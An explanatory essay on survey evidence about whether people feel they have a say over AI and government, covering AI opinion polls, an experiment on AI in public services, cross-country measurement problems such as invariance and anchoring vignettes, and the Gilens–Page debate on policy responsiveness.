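Survey researchers can reduce this problem by asking separately whether people want control, whether they think they have it, and what happened the last time they tried to use it, such as whether a website let them in after they refused to be tracked. As with the couriers, answers about what happened depend least on what people have come to expect. It would be better still to run an experiment in which a company offers a random half of its users the same service at the same price without the data collection. If most switched, their earlier use had not meant that they approved of the collection. If few switched, those who stayed might be content, or they might doubt that the company would keep its promise, so the researchers would also have to ask whether they believed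 it.

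## Do people feel they have a say over AI?

Most Americans feel they have little say over AI, but having a say can mean several things. A person can usually decide whether to use a chatbot. They have less say over whether their hospital uses AI to read their scans, and hardly any influence on the laws that cover either. They may still be confident that lawmakers will write those laws well. Pollsters have asked about all four, and it is easy to mistake an answer about one for an answer about another.

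### At home and at the doctor's

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. Fifty-seven percent said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, 30 percent said they had some, and 13 percent said they had a lot. Sixty-one percent wanted more control over how it is used.

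Pew Research Center asked the same two questions in 2024 and reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 59 percent felt they had little or no control and 55 percent wanted more. The two-point change in felt control could easily be chance. The share who wanted more control rose by six points, while the share who weren't sure what they wanted fell by five. People seem to have been making up their minds about AI, and there is little sign that they felt they were losing control.

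These answers depend on whether people recognize AI when they encounter it. In 2024, 27 percent of adults thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, but 79 percent of the AI experts Pew surveyed thought people in the United States did. If the experts are right, someone who has never used a chatbot may report having a lot of control over AI even though it selects most of what they read online.

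People are even less sure about what institutions do. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. Fifty-three percent said they had little or no say over whether a healthcare provider uses AI in their care, and 63 percent wanted more say. But 46 percent didn't know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, while only 14 percent were unsure how much say they had. At least 32 percent of adults therefore estimated their say without knowing whether AI had been used. A patient whom nobody asked can reasonably conclude that she had no say, but it is harder to see how she could know that she had a lot.

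The 53 percent for healthcare can't be compared directly with the 57 percent for life in general, because only the healthcare results include people who weren't sure. Among people who gave a definite answer about healthcare, about 62 percent felt they had little or no say.

White adults were the most likely to feel this way, at 60 percent, compared with 43 percent of Black adults, 42 percent of Asian adults and 40 percent of Hispanic adults. Pew Research Center's *White adults are more likely than other racial and ethnic groups* shows that 12 percent of white adults felt they had a lot of say, compared with 23 percent of Black adults and 27 percent of Hispanic adults. White patients probably don't have the least influence over their doctors' software. They were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want their doctor to tell them about AI used for diagnoses or scans, so they may expect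 more say and notice when they don't have it.

### Who decides about AI

Few surveys ask people whether they can influence how society governs AI. The closest result comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), which reports a late 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents, drawn from a panel whose members were invited at random. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, asked how far people felt that current decisions about AI represent their views and values. Half felt unrepresented and 27 percent felt represented. Older people were more likely to feel unrepresented, at 57 percent of those aged 65 to 74 compared with 40 percent of those aged 18 to 24.

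People can feel represented without having any influence. A software engineer who likes the government's AI policy may feel well represented even though she had no part in shaping it, and would feel unrepresented if it changed to one she disliked.

Having confidence in the people who govern AI (trust) is different from feeling able to influence them (efficacy). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. That share fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans but rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats, after a Republican replaced a Democrat as president. The share with little confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly stayed at 59 percent overall, but it fell by seven points among Republicans and rose by six among Democrats.

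*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, published in October 2026. Thirty-nine percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be an important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. The statement doesn't specify which humans should be in control, so agreement with it doesn't necessarily mean that people want a say themselves. Someone who wants engineers at a large company to keep firm control of their systems could agree with it, as could someone who wants a referendum.

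The same is true of other questions about humans and machines. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on matters such as loans, hiring or parole without human supervision. Human supervision doesn't necessarily give the people affected a say, since parole applicants also have very little influence over a human parole board.

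The table shows which of these questions can reveal a change over time. All figures are for the United States unless marked.

| Answer | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives | 59% (2024) | 57% (June 2025) |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% (2024) | 61% (June 2025) |
| Little or no say over AI in their healthcare | None | 53% (June 2026) |
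| Want more say over AI in their healthcare | None | 63% (June 2026) |
| Feel unrepresented in decisions about AI (UK) | None | 50% (November 2024) |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 62% (2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
| Trust neither party to handle AI well | None | 39% (September 2026) |

None of these trends has been measured more than twice, and the question closest to external political efficacy has been asked only once. These polls therefore cannot show whether people have come to feel less able to influence AI policy in the past two years.

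Small changes between two surveys also need to be interpreted carefully. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of mostly the same people, taken about four months apart. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, which is within the margin of error. Individual answers changed more than the averages did. People's expectations of AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys, so many people gave a different answer the second time. The surveys could still detect a large shift in opinion, since opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent.

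### Wanting control, fearing AI and lacking influence

People may want more control over AI even if they feel they already have some. In Pew's survey of AI experts, the experts were less likely than the public to feel that they had little or no control over AI in their lives (46 percent against 59), but about as likely to want more (57 percent against 55). Experts at universities and private companies were almost equally likely to feel they lacked control, yet 61 percent of the university experts wanted more, compared with 50 percent of those at companies. Perceived control therefore does not explain this difference. Perhaps people who work for AI companies worry less about what those companies do.

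Concern about AI and the wish for more control over it have followed different trends. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the yearly share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the longest of the American series on AI. That share jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has hardly moved since. Between 2024 and 2025, when the share who wanted more control rose by six points, concern went from 51 to 50 percent. Rising concern does not necessarily mean growing powerlessness, because someone can feel quite able to avoid AI and still fear what it will do to other people's jobs.

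People who want more control don't necessarily want less AI. In the June 2025 survey, 73 percent of adults were willing to let AI help with their daily activities at least a little, so at least 34 percent both wanted more control and would accept AI's help. Some chatbot users feel that AI gives them more control over their own lives.

People also don't always want to exercise control themselves. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72 percent chose laws and regulation, up from 62 percent two years earlier, and 65 percent chose procedures for appealing against AI decisions. A right of appeal gives people some influence over their own cases, while a law may protect them well without giving them any influence, unless they helped choose the people who wrote it.

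The polls can't show whether people actually lack influence. Most Americans already felt in 2019 that they had little control over data about them, so some of the answers about AI probably reflect an older feeling about technology in general. That feeling may well be justified, but it isn't evidence that AI has reduced anyone's influence.

### Good news about AI that makes people feel less in control

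Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran an experiment with 1,201 participants in the United Kingdom to test whether AI causes people to feel that they have lost control. They started from principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) but can't watch everything the agent does, as when a homeowner hires a builder. In a democracy, citizens are the ultimate principals, and a government that gives work to AI adds another agent they can't easily watch.

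Wuttke and colleagues expected people to react badly to three problems. The government may be unable to manage without the AI (dependency), citizens may have no practical way to challenge the AI's decisions (contestability), and nobody may understand how it reaches them (assessability). They call the overall danger "failure by success", in which people trust AI at first because it works well, governments use more of it, and the public only notices the problems later.

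Each participant read three short descriptions of how a public service might work, one about tax returns, one about welfare applications and one about bail decisions, in random order. For each service, chance decided which of five versions they saw:

- **Human:** Officials or judges do the work, with delays, mistakes or inconsistent decisions.
- **Benefits:** AI does much of the work faster and more consistently.
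- **Dependency:** The benefits text, plus a warning that officials have lost the skills to check the AI or replace it.
- **Contestability:** The benefits text, plus a warning that people can hardly get a human to review a wrong decision.
- **Assessability:** The benefits text, plus a warning that the developer keeps the AI's criteria secret.

After each description, participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two of them, both about "this country," measured loss of control:

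- People are "losing control over the important decisions of government."
- The decisions that affect the participant's life come from "anonymous forces beyond my control."

Two other statements measured whether people trust the government to act in citizens' best interests and to make quick and good decisions. The table shows the average for each pair. The trust figures for the three warnings are calculated from the published effects.

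| Version | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| Benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

People who read only about AI's benefits trusted the government more, and also felt that they had lost more control. Felt loss of control rose by 0.36 points, a modest effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. A random reader of the benefits text would report more loss of control than a random reader of the human version about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the text had no effect.

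The warnings had much larger effects. Mentioning dependency raised the share of answers above the midpoint of the loss-of-control scale from 45 to 82 percent. The dependency version includes the whole benefits text, which accounts for about 0.36 points of its 1.29-point rise. The warning added the other 0.93.

Surprisingly, reading about the benefits of AI made people feel less in control. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that this is because people find AI impersonal and alien. Their pre-test, with 301 other participants, suggests a simpler explanation. Readers of the benefits text agreed more strongly than readers of the human version, by 0.81 points, that the government could no longer function effectively without AI, although the text didn't mention this. They seem to have inferred that a government that hands over its work to AI may come to depend on it.

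The evidence that the benefits text increases felt loss of control is stronger for the three services combined than for each one separately. Felt loss of control rose by 0.43 points for bail, 0.35 for tax and 0.23 for welfare. Wuttke and colleagues call the finding robust in all three, but the 95 percent confidence interval for welfare just includes zero. The estimates are close enough that the effect for welfare may be no different from the others.

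### What an imagined government can show

Wuttke and colleagues recruited participants from Prolific, an opt-in panel, paid them 90 pence each, and matched them to the UK population on sex, age and political affiliation. But people who answer online surveys for money may be more at ease with technology than the general public, and some answers on opt-in panels now come from AI programs. Because participants were randomly assigned a version to read, the kind of person who joins Prolific can't explain the differences between versions. It could affect the size of those differences, however, and the average of 4.14 for the human version is a poor guide to how the British public feels.

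The rise in trust may have little to do with AI. The human version describes slow or inconsistent officials and the benefits version describes fast, consistent software, so participants may have just liked the better service. No participants read about human officials who had become faster. The same flaw probably made the increase in felt loss of control look smaller. If good service reassures people, AI that was no better than the officials it replaced might have raised felt loss of control by more than 0.36 points.

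The warnings also come close to giving participants the answer. The tax version of the dependency text describes the authority as "at the mercy of the AI system," so someone who then agrees that the country is losing control may only be repeating the text. The contestability text for tax describes decisions by "an anonymous machine" shortly before participants are asked about "anonymous forces." Participants also had to imagine that their country worked this way and then rate statements about "this country," so some may have rated the imaginary Britain and others the real one.

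The large effects still show that people regard a government that can't manage without its AI as having lost control. But they don't show how many people would notice if this happened. In real life, people would get their tax refund early without being told that the last official who could check the calculation had been laid off.

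## Can feelings of control be compared between countries?

Most polls about control over AI cover a single country, but two older questions about control over one's own life have been asked in much of the world. The World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries every few years, asks respondents to rate from 1 to 10 how much "freedom of choice and control" they have over the way their lives turn out. Exploring the Problem Space (2022), a blog that compares the results by country, quotes the question's introduction, which states that some people feel completely free, while others feel that what they do has no real effect on what happens to them.

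The Gallup World Poll asks people in more than 140 countries whether they are "satisfied with your freedom to choose what you do with your life" (Gallup, 2018). This differs from asking how much freedom they feel they have, because someone who wants little freedom can be satisfied with little.

Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) reports that a median of 82 percent of adults across 138 countries were satisfied with their freedom in life in 2025, up from 71 percent in 2006. More than 90 percent were satisfied in Vietnam, Cambodia, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, but only 48 percent in Greece. In the United States, Britain and France, roughly three in four were satisfied, down 13 to 16 points since 2006. Freedom House, which rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, gives Greece a high score and Vietnam a very low one. Across all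 countries, its ratings are only loosely related to Gallup's results.

Gallup offers several explanations. Its question is about daily life, not political rights, people in restrictive countries may feel pressure to say they are satisfied, and satisfaction with freedom is closely correlated with how people feel about their household finances. A Vietnamese shop owner whose income has doubled may actually have more choices than her parents did. But people in two countries could also have equal control over their lives and give different answers.

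### Why similar lives can get different answers

Translation is the most obvious obstacle to comparison. The French word *contrôle*, for example, often means an inspection. ICPSR (2004), in an article on the International Social Survey Programme, warns that the differences in language and culture that make international surveys worth doing also make it hard to ask equivalent questions. People can interpret even an accurately translated question differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, considered asking people to rate the health of someone who can run 20 kilometers. Some people who tried out the question in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

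Interviewers in different countries may also handle the same question differently. *Conditional Values* (2026) uses World Values Survey interviews from 24 countries to study attitudes to AI, and cautions that a shared codebook can't establish that the national translations are equivalent. For one question, the data from Morocco and Singapore contain no "not heard" answers, probably because of how interviewers asked the question or recorded the answers.

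People also use answer scales differently. Some favor the ends and others avoid them, which matters if a researcher counts only answers from 8 to 10, as the blog does. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found that most respondents treat the steps of a scale as roughly equal, and that departures from this have little to do with social background. That is fairly reassuring, but two people with the same sense of control can both use evenly spaced steps while one answers two points higher throughout.

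Differences in expectations may be the hardest problem to fix. King and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen on the Indian state of Kerala, where people live longer than in any other state but report the most illness. People in Bihar, which has very poor medical facilities, report the least. Americans report even higher rates of the same diseases than Keralites do. People who see doctors regularly presumably learn about more of their illnesses and expect better health. If felt control works the same way, people could report less control as they gain more, because they start to notice what they still can't do.

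### What a test of comparability can detect

Survey researchers describe these distortions with an equation:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude the researcher wants to measure is how much control a person feels. The loading is how many points the answer moves when that feeling rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer someone would give if the feeling were zero, and the error is random variation, which mostly averages out in a large sample. Measurement invariance requires the same loading and the same intercept in every country.

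Suppose people in two countries feel equally in control, averaging 4 on the underlying scale, and the loading is 1 in both. If the intercept is 2 in the first country but 3 in the second, because people there like to sound cheerful, the average answers are 6 and 7. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that people in the second country feel more in control.

Equal loadings are enough to compare relationships across countries, such as how steeply felt control rises with income. Everyone in a country shares the same intercept, so it drops out when researchers compare richer and poorer people there. Comparing national averages also requires equal intercepts. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, an introduction to these tests for political scientists, calls equal loadings metric invariance and equal intercepts scalar invariance. In surveys of many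 countries, scalar invariance is usually the one that fails.

A test for invariance needs several questions about the same attitude. Suppose a survey has three, each with a loading of 1, and one country's averages exceed another's by 1, 1 and 3 points. A real difference in attitude would raise all three averages equally, so the question with the 3-point gap probably has a different intercept in the two countries. If the survey had asked only that question, researchers couldn't tell whether the gap came from the attitude, the intercept or both. The World Values Survey and Gallup items are both single questions, so researchers can't test either of them this way. Even with several questions, the test can't detect when people in one country add a point to every answer, because that raises all the averages equally, just as a real difference would.

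Changes within a country are safer to interpret than rankings between countries. If a country's intercept stays the same, it cancels out when researchers subtract the 2006 figure from the 2025 figure. Greece's 22-point fall since 2006 is therefore better evidence than its position below Vietnam. Interpreting trends in the long American series on political efficacy also requires assuming a constant intercept. But intercepts can change. Americans may have less freedom to run their lives than in 2006, or they may have become harder to satisfy.

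### How much does a failed test matter?

Researchers have argued about this for years, mostly over other items in the World Values Survey, which are combined into indices of values on subjects such as religion, gender equality and personal autonomy. Those items do not measure felt control, but a longer questionnaire about control would raise the same dispute.

Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that two long-established dimensions of values exist as consistent attitudes. They found somewhat stronger evidence for the political scientist Christian Welzel's newer indices of secular and "emancipative" values, but these seemed comparable only among a few advanced democracies.

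Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue in *Non-invariance* (2023) that much of the failure has an arithmetic cause. The tests depend on how strongly answers correlate, and that correlation is limited when nearly everyone is at one end of a scale. If half of a country says yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, the correlation between the answers can be as high as 1. If 50 percent say yes to the first and 95 percent to the second, it can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone who says yes to the first also says yes to the second. Two countries could therefore show very different correlations even if everyone understood the questions in the same way.

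Welzel and colleagues would rather check whether an index is related to the variables it should be related to. Rudnev (2016) published an earlier version of this argument in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, where Welzel complains that researchers discard indices with strong and meaningful links to other variables because their items don't cohere.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor-analytic methods for answers in fixed categories already exist, so the tests can still work when averages are near the end of a scale. They also object that checking whether an index correlates with outside measures assumes comparability. This objection is hard to answer. If people in rich countries gave higher answers only because of how they use scales, the index would still correlate with national wealth, and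 that correlation could easily be mistaken for evidence that the index is comparable.

Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, responded with a mathematical proof that unequal averages on closed scales are enough to make invariance tests fail. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) also argues that these tests are rarely appropriate for comparative psychology. Both papers are probably right that a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. But that doesn't show that the national averages are comparable, and anyone who ranks countries needs some reason to think they are.

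*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* tested an index of liberal ideas about democracy in 60 countries. The standard tests didn't support accurate comparisons, but a method that tolerates some differences in loadings and intercepts still gave reasonably precise national averages.

Researchers can't test a single question for invariance, but they can check how its answers relate to other measures. Answers to Gallup's question are strongly related to household finances and only weakly related to political freedom. The question may therefore be a decent measure of personal circumstances, but a country's high score is poor evidence that its citizens have any political influence.

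### Asking everyone to judge the same people

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person, whom all respondents rate on the scale they use for themselves. If people in two countries rate the same imaginary person differently, the researcher learns how their use of the scale differs. Vignettes can therefore help even when a survey has only one question about an attitude.

King and colleagues applied the method to political influence in four steps:

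1. Ask respondents how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. The five answers run from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say").
2. Describe several people who lack clean drinking water, in random order and, where possible, with names that suit the respondent's culture.
3. Ask how much say each of these people has, with the same five answers.
4. Replace the respondent's own answer with its position among their ratings of the imaginary people.

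Moses, who has the least say, can't vote, feels that nobody in government cares and "suffers in silence." Jane could vote for an opposition party that promises to help, but is sure that the government will win. Alison and her neighbors support an opposition candidate who looks likely to win. Two others fall in between. With only Moses, Jane and Alison, the new score runs from 1 to 7:

| Respondent's own answer | New score |
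|---|---|
| Below Moses | 1 |
| Same as Moses | 2 |
| Between Moses and Jane | 3 |
| Same as Jane | 4 |
| Between Jane and Alison | 5 |
| Same as Alison | 6 |
| Above Alison | 7 |

Here are the answers of two invented respondents:

| | Farmer in China | Shopkeeper in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Own say | 3 | 2 |
| Moses | 2 | 1 |
| Jane | 4 | 2 |
| Alison | 5 | 4 |
| **New score** | **3** | **4** |

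The farmer reports having more say than the shopkeeper reports, but also rates Moses, Jane and Alison higher than the shopkeeper does. Relative to these ratings, the farmer ranks below Jane and the shopkeeper ranks level with her, so the order of the farmer and the shopkeeper reverses. Ties make the new score less certain. Someone who rates themselves, Moses and Jane at 2 could have a new score of 2, 3 or 4.

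The same reversal happened in real data. In 2002, King and colleagues surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in an election that observers considered free and fair, and nothing like that had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans. When the researchers measured the answers against the vignettes, the Mexicans ranked higher. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses, one of the vignette characters.

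In a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex and education, the Chinese respondents were 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans without the vignettes and 0.36 below them with the vignettes. The reversal occurred mainly because the Chinese respondents had lower standards, so a position that a Mexican would call "no say at all" often counted as a little say in China.

These were trial surveys in a few provinces, and they covered only influence through elections. The corrected result is persuasive mainly because it matches what was already known about the two countries, and that check isn't available where the right answer is unknown.

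Eyesight provides a better check on the vignette method because it can be measured directly. King and colleagues also used vignettes in China and Slovakia, where some respondents took an eye test. On average, people in the Chinese sample did worse on the test. When respondents were asked how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across the road, their answers showed no clear difference between the countries, but the answers corrected with vignettes also showed worse eyesight in the Chinese sample.

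### When people don't judge others as they judge themselves

The method relies on two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the answer scale the same way for themselves as for the imaginary people. Vignette equivalence means everyone understands each description the same way, apart from random error.

Fear could break response consistency, because a nervous respondent might exaggerate their own say in government but rate Moses honestly. If Chinese respondents did this, their true position was even lower than the corrected figures, so this kind of fear can't explain the reversal.

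A failure of vignette equivalence would be more damaging. King and colleagues mention that some respondents might think of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections. If Chinese respondents assumed that Moses could ask a well-connected cousin for help, they would have given him a higher rating, and the correction would have pushed their own scores down too far.

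Most tests of these assumptions concern health, because researchers can compare people's answers with physical and mental tests. In *Slipping Anchor*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions among older people in England, using memory tests, walking speed and other measures. They rejected both for mental functioning and for mobility, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

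The correction also slightly weakened the self-ratings' correlation with the objective measures, from 0.51 to 0.46 for mental functioning and from 0.42 to 0.40 for mobility, even though more than 93 percent of respondents ranked the imaginary patients consistently with the intended order. People can agree that one patient is worse off than another and still disagree about how much worse. Bago d'Uva and colleagues mention a study of drinking in which vignettes did bring self-reports closer to an objective measure, perhaps because drinking is a narrower subject.

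*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* examined people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. The two assumptions behind anchoring vignettes, response consistency and vignette equivalence, both failed between countries, although vignette equivalence held within some of them. This is a problem because people mostly want to use the method to compare countries.

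Better vignettes might help, but changes that strengthen one assumption can weaken the other. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* explains that more detail helps people understand a description in the same way but can also make the imaginary person less like the respondent, who may then judge that person by a different standard. Question order also matters. King and colleagues recommended asking people about themselves first, but Bago d'Uva and colleagues cite a later study by Hopkins and King in which asking about the imaginary people first gave more plausible results for political efficacy.

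Vignettes are therefore more convincing as evidence that raw rankings can mislead than as a way to correct them. They can also help explain why standards differ. In *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments*, Zhou (2024) used vignettes in online surveys in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States. People in the authoritarian countries tended to apply lower standards when they rated how far they trusted their government and how responsive it was. After also comparing Beijing and Taipei, Zhou concluded that fast economic growth was a more likely cause of these lower standards than authoritarian rule.

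If that is right, people in a booming economy could lose political influence and still report having as much as before, because their standards had fallen too. Survey researchers could check for this by repeating the same vignettes in the same country every few years. If ratings of Moses rise, people's standards have probably fallen.

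## Does felt political influence follow actual influence on policy?

Anchoring vignettes can show that people apply different standards when they rate their own say in government, but not how much say anyone actually has. To find that out, political scientists measure policy responsiveness by collecting old polls about proposed policies and checking whether the government later adopted each one. If the government adopts popular proposals more often than unpopular ones, policy is at least moving with public opinion.

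Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, writes the relationship as

policy = α + β × preferences + error.

The slope β, the usual measure of responsiveness, is how much more likely a policy is to be adopted as public support for it rises. The constant α covers whatever makes adoption more or less likely at every level of support. If β is zero, public support has no effect on adoption. But the public contains groups who want different things, and each group could have its own β.

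### Three groups and 1,779 proposals

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) tried to estimate the influence of several groups at once. They used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that each asked whether people favored or opposed a specific change in federal policy. Gilens and a team of assistants searched news reports and government records to find out whether each change happened within four years.

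The surveys recorded income, so Gilens and Page could estimate support among people in the middle of the income distribution, whom they treated as average citizens. They did the same for people at the 90th percentile, whom they called affluent and used as a stand-in for economic elites. For interest groups, they counted the powerful lobbies on each side and calculated

ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1),

where F is the number in favor, O is the number opposed, and a lobby with only a mild preference counts as half. Five lobbies in favor and none against give about 1.8, while ten give only 2.4, because each extra lobby presumably adds less than the one before.

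| Group | Effect measured alone | Effect with the other two held constant | Chance of adoption, from low to high support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | About 30% throughout |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 | 18% to 45% |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | 16% to 47% |

Each group seems to influence policy when measured alone, but the effect for average citizens almost disappeared when Gilens and Page held the other two groups constant. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. Lobbies didn't give them indirect influence either, since lobbies' positions had almost no correlation with what average citizens wanted (0.04), and business lobbies' positions were slightly negatively correlated with it (−0.10).

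No group in these data reliably gets the policies it wants. Proposals with strong support from both the affluent and the lobbies passed only 56 percent of the time, and proposals that 80 percent of the public favored passed about 43 percent of the time. The preferences of all three groups together explain about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. The rest may come from imprecise measurement or from causes largely unrelated to these groups.

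### Winning without influence

Earlier researchers had found that American policy agrees with majority opinion about two thirds of the time. Gilens and Page don't dispute this, but they think average citizens often get the policies they want because they happen to agree with people who do have influence.

Imagine 100 proposals in a country whose government does whatever the rich want:

| Who is in favor | Proposals | Government's decision |
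|---|---|---|
| The rich and the middle class | 40 | Adopts all |
| Only the rich | 10 | Adopts all |
| Only the middle class | 10 | Rejects all |
| Neither | 40 | Rejects all |

Of the 100 proposals, the government adopts every one that the rich favor and no others, whatever the middle class thinks. The middle class still gets what it wants on 80 of them, because the government adopts 40 of the 50 that the middle class favors and rejects 40 of the 50 that it opposes. A researcher who looked only at the middle class would conclude that it was very powerful. But if the middle class changed its mind about all 100, the government would make the same decisions, and the middle class would get what it wants on only 20.

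*The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (Gilens, 2015) describes this as the difference between influencing policy and merely agreeing with it. Agreement can also grow without any gain in influence. If the rich persuaded the middle class to share their view of the 20 disputed proposals, the middle class would get the outcome it wanted on all 100. Gilens and Page acknowledge that such persuasion might partly explain why average and affluent Americans want similar things.

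Affluent people can also look influential because middle-income people happen to agree with them. In *Who Gets Represented?*, a 2011 book edited by Enns and Wlezien, average preferences on welfare differ by more than 30 points between high-income and low-income Americans, and middle-income people are much closer to those with high incomes. A politician who followed only the middle would therefore give the affluent most of what they wanted on welfare.

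Critics have pointed out that average Americans often get their way even when they disagree with the affluent. In Gilens and Page's data, majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on 185 questions, and the median-income side won on 47 percent of them. But win rates are a poor measure of influence. If each proposal had a 30 percent chance of passing regardless of public opinion, and average citizens opposed six in ten of the disputed ones, they would win 54 percent of the disputes on average (70 percent of those they opposed and 30 percent of those they favored) without having any influence.

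### What the critics found

The people Gilens and Page call affluent weren't very rich. Their household income was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, and Enns compares them to a family of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Such families seem unlikely to dominate American politics. Gilens and Page reply that the views of the top 2 percent of earners correlate much more strongly with those of the top 10 percent (0.91 across 13 questions) than with those of the average respondent (0.69). They argue that using the affluent as an imperfect stand-in for elites makes elites look less influential than they are. Enns doesn't accept the stand-in and thinks the data can't show anything about the very rich.

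A more technical problem is that average and affluent Americans agree so often that support in the two groups has a correlation of 0.94 across the proposals. Gilens and Page attribute part of that to errors that affect both groups' answers in the same survey, and their correction lowers it to 0.78. A high correlation makes a regression's estimates less precise but doesn't by itself bias them. These estimates, with standard errors of 0.08, were still precise enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.76. However, this depends on the correction being right. Enns found that the results change a great deal with the assumed amount of shared error, and thinks Gilens and Page almost certainly assumed too much.

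Gilens had also tried the simpler approach of keeping only proposals on which support differed by more than ten points between two income groups. For the poor (the 10th income percentile) and the affluent, this left 723 proposals. The estimated effect was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. Enns argues that selecting proposals this way created Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

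An invented example shows how. Each row contains the same number of proposals.

| Who likes the proposals more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Both among the proposals that the affluent like more and among those that the poor like more, the government is 10 percentage points more likely to adopt a proposal when support among the poor is 20 points higher. But in the table as a whole, the government adopts 35 percent of proposals whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of the poor support them, so the poor seem to have no influence. Adoption rises from 25 to 45 percent as support among the affluent increases.

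Two different kinds of government could have produced these figures. One ignores the poor, and a proposal's chance of adoption is 10 percent plus half of the affluent's support. The other gives both groups equal weight, and the chance is 5 percent plus a quarter of each group's support, but something else, such as lobbying, adds 10 points when the affluent like a proposal more than the poor do.

Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which both groups had equal influence, and Gilens's method gave estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as in the real data. When Enns allowed the two kinds of proposals to have different starting levels, the estimates from the real data became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. The poor may still have no influence, because methods that remove the paradox also indicate that the poor have influence in simulations where only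 the affluent do. Enns concludes that these data can't show whose preferences affect policy.

### Something still favors what the affluent prefer

In the real data, the odds of adoption were about twice as high for proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did as for proposals that the poor liked more, even when affluent support was the same. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, asked Enns whether this wasn't close to what people had always taken from Gilens's work. Gelman also suggested that officials could match the views of richer voters without responding to them, because political differences between Republican and Democratic states follow the views of richer residents more closely than those of poorer residents.

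Enns doubts that the higher odds benefit the affluent. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare. That gap raised the cut's predicted chance of passing, even though 83 percent of the affluent didn't support it. Enns also thinks it absurd that politicians would track the difference between two income groups' opinions. They wouldn't need to, though, if lobbies or much richer donors were pushing the proposals the affluent favor more. Enns considers this possible, and agrees with Gelman that influence probably rises a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top.

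Enns found that policy follows the opinion of the general public after accounting for lobbies. The estimated effect was 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business lobbies and 1.11 for mass-membership groups, and the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. But the general public's opinion has a correlation of 0.95 with affluent opinion. If only the affluent influenced policy, the general public would still look influential, as the middle class did in the imaginary country.

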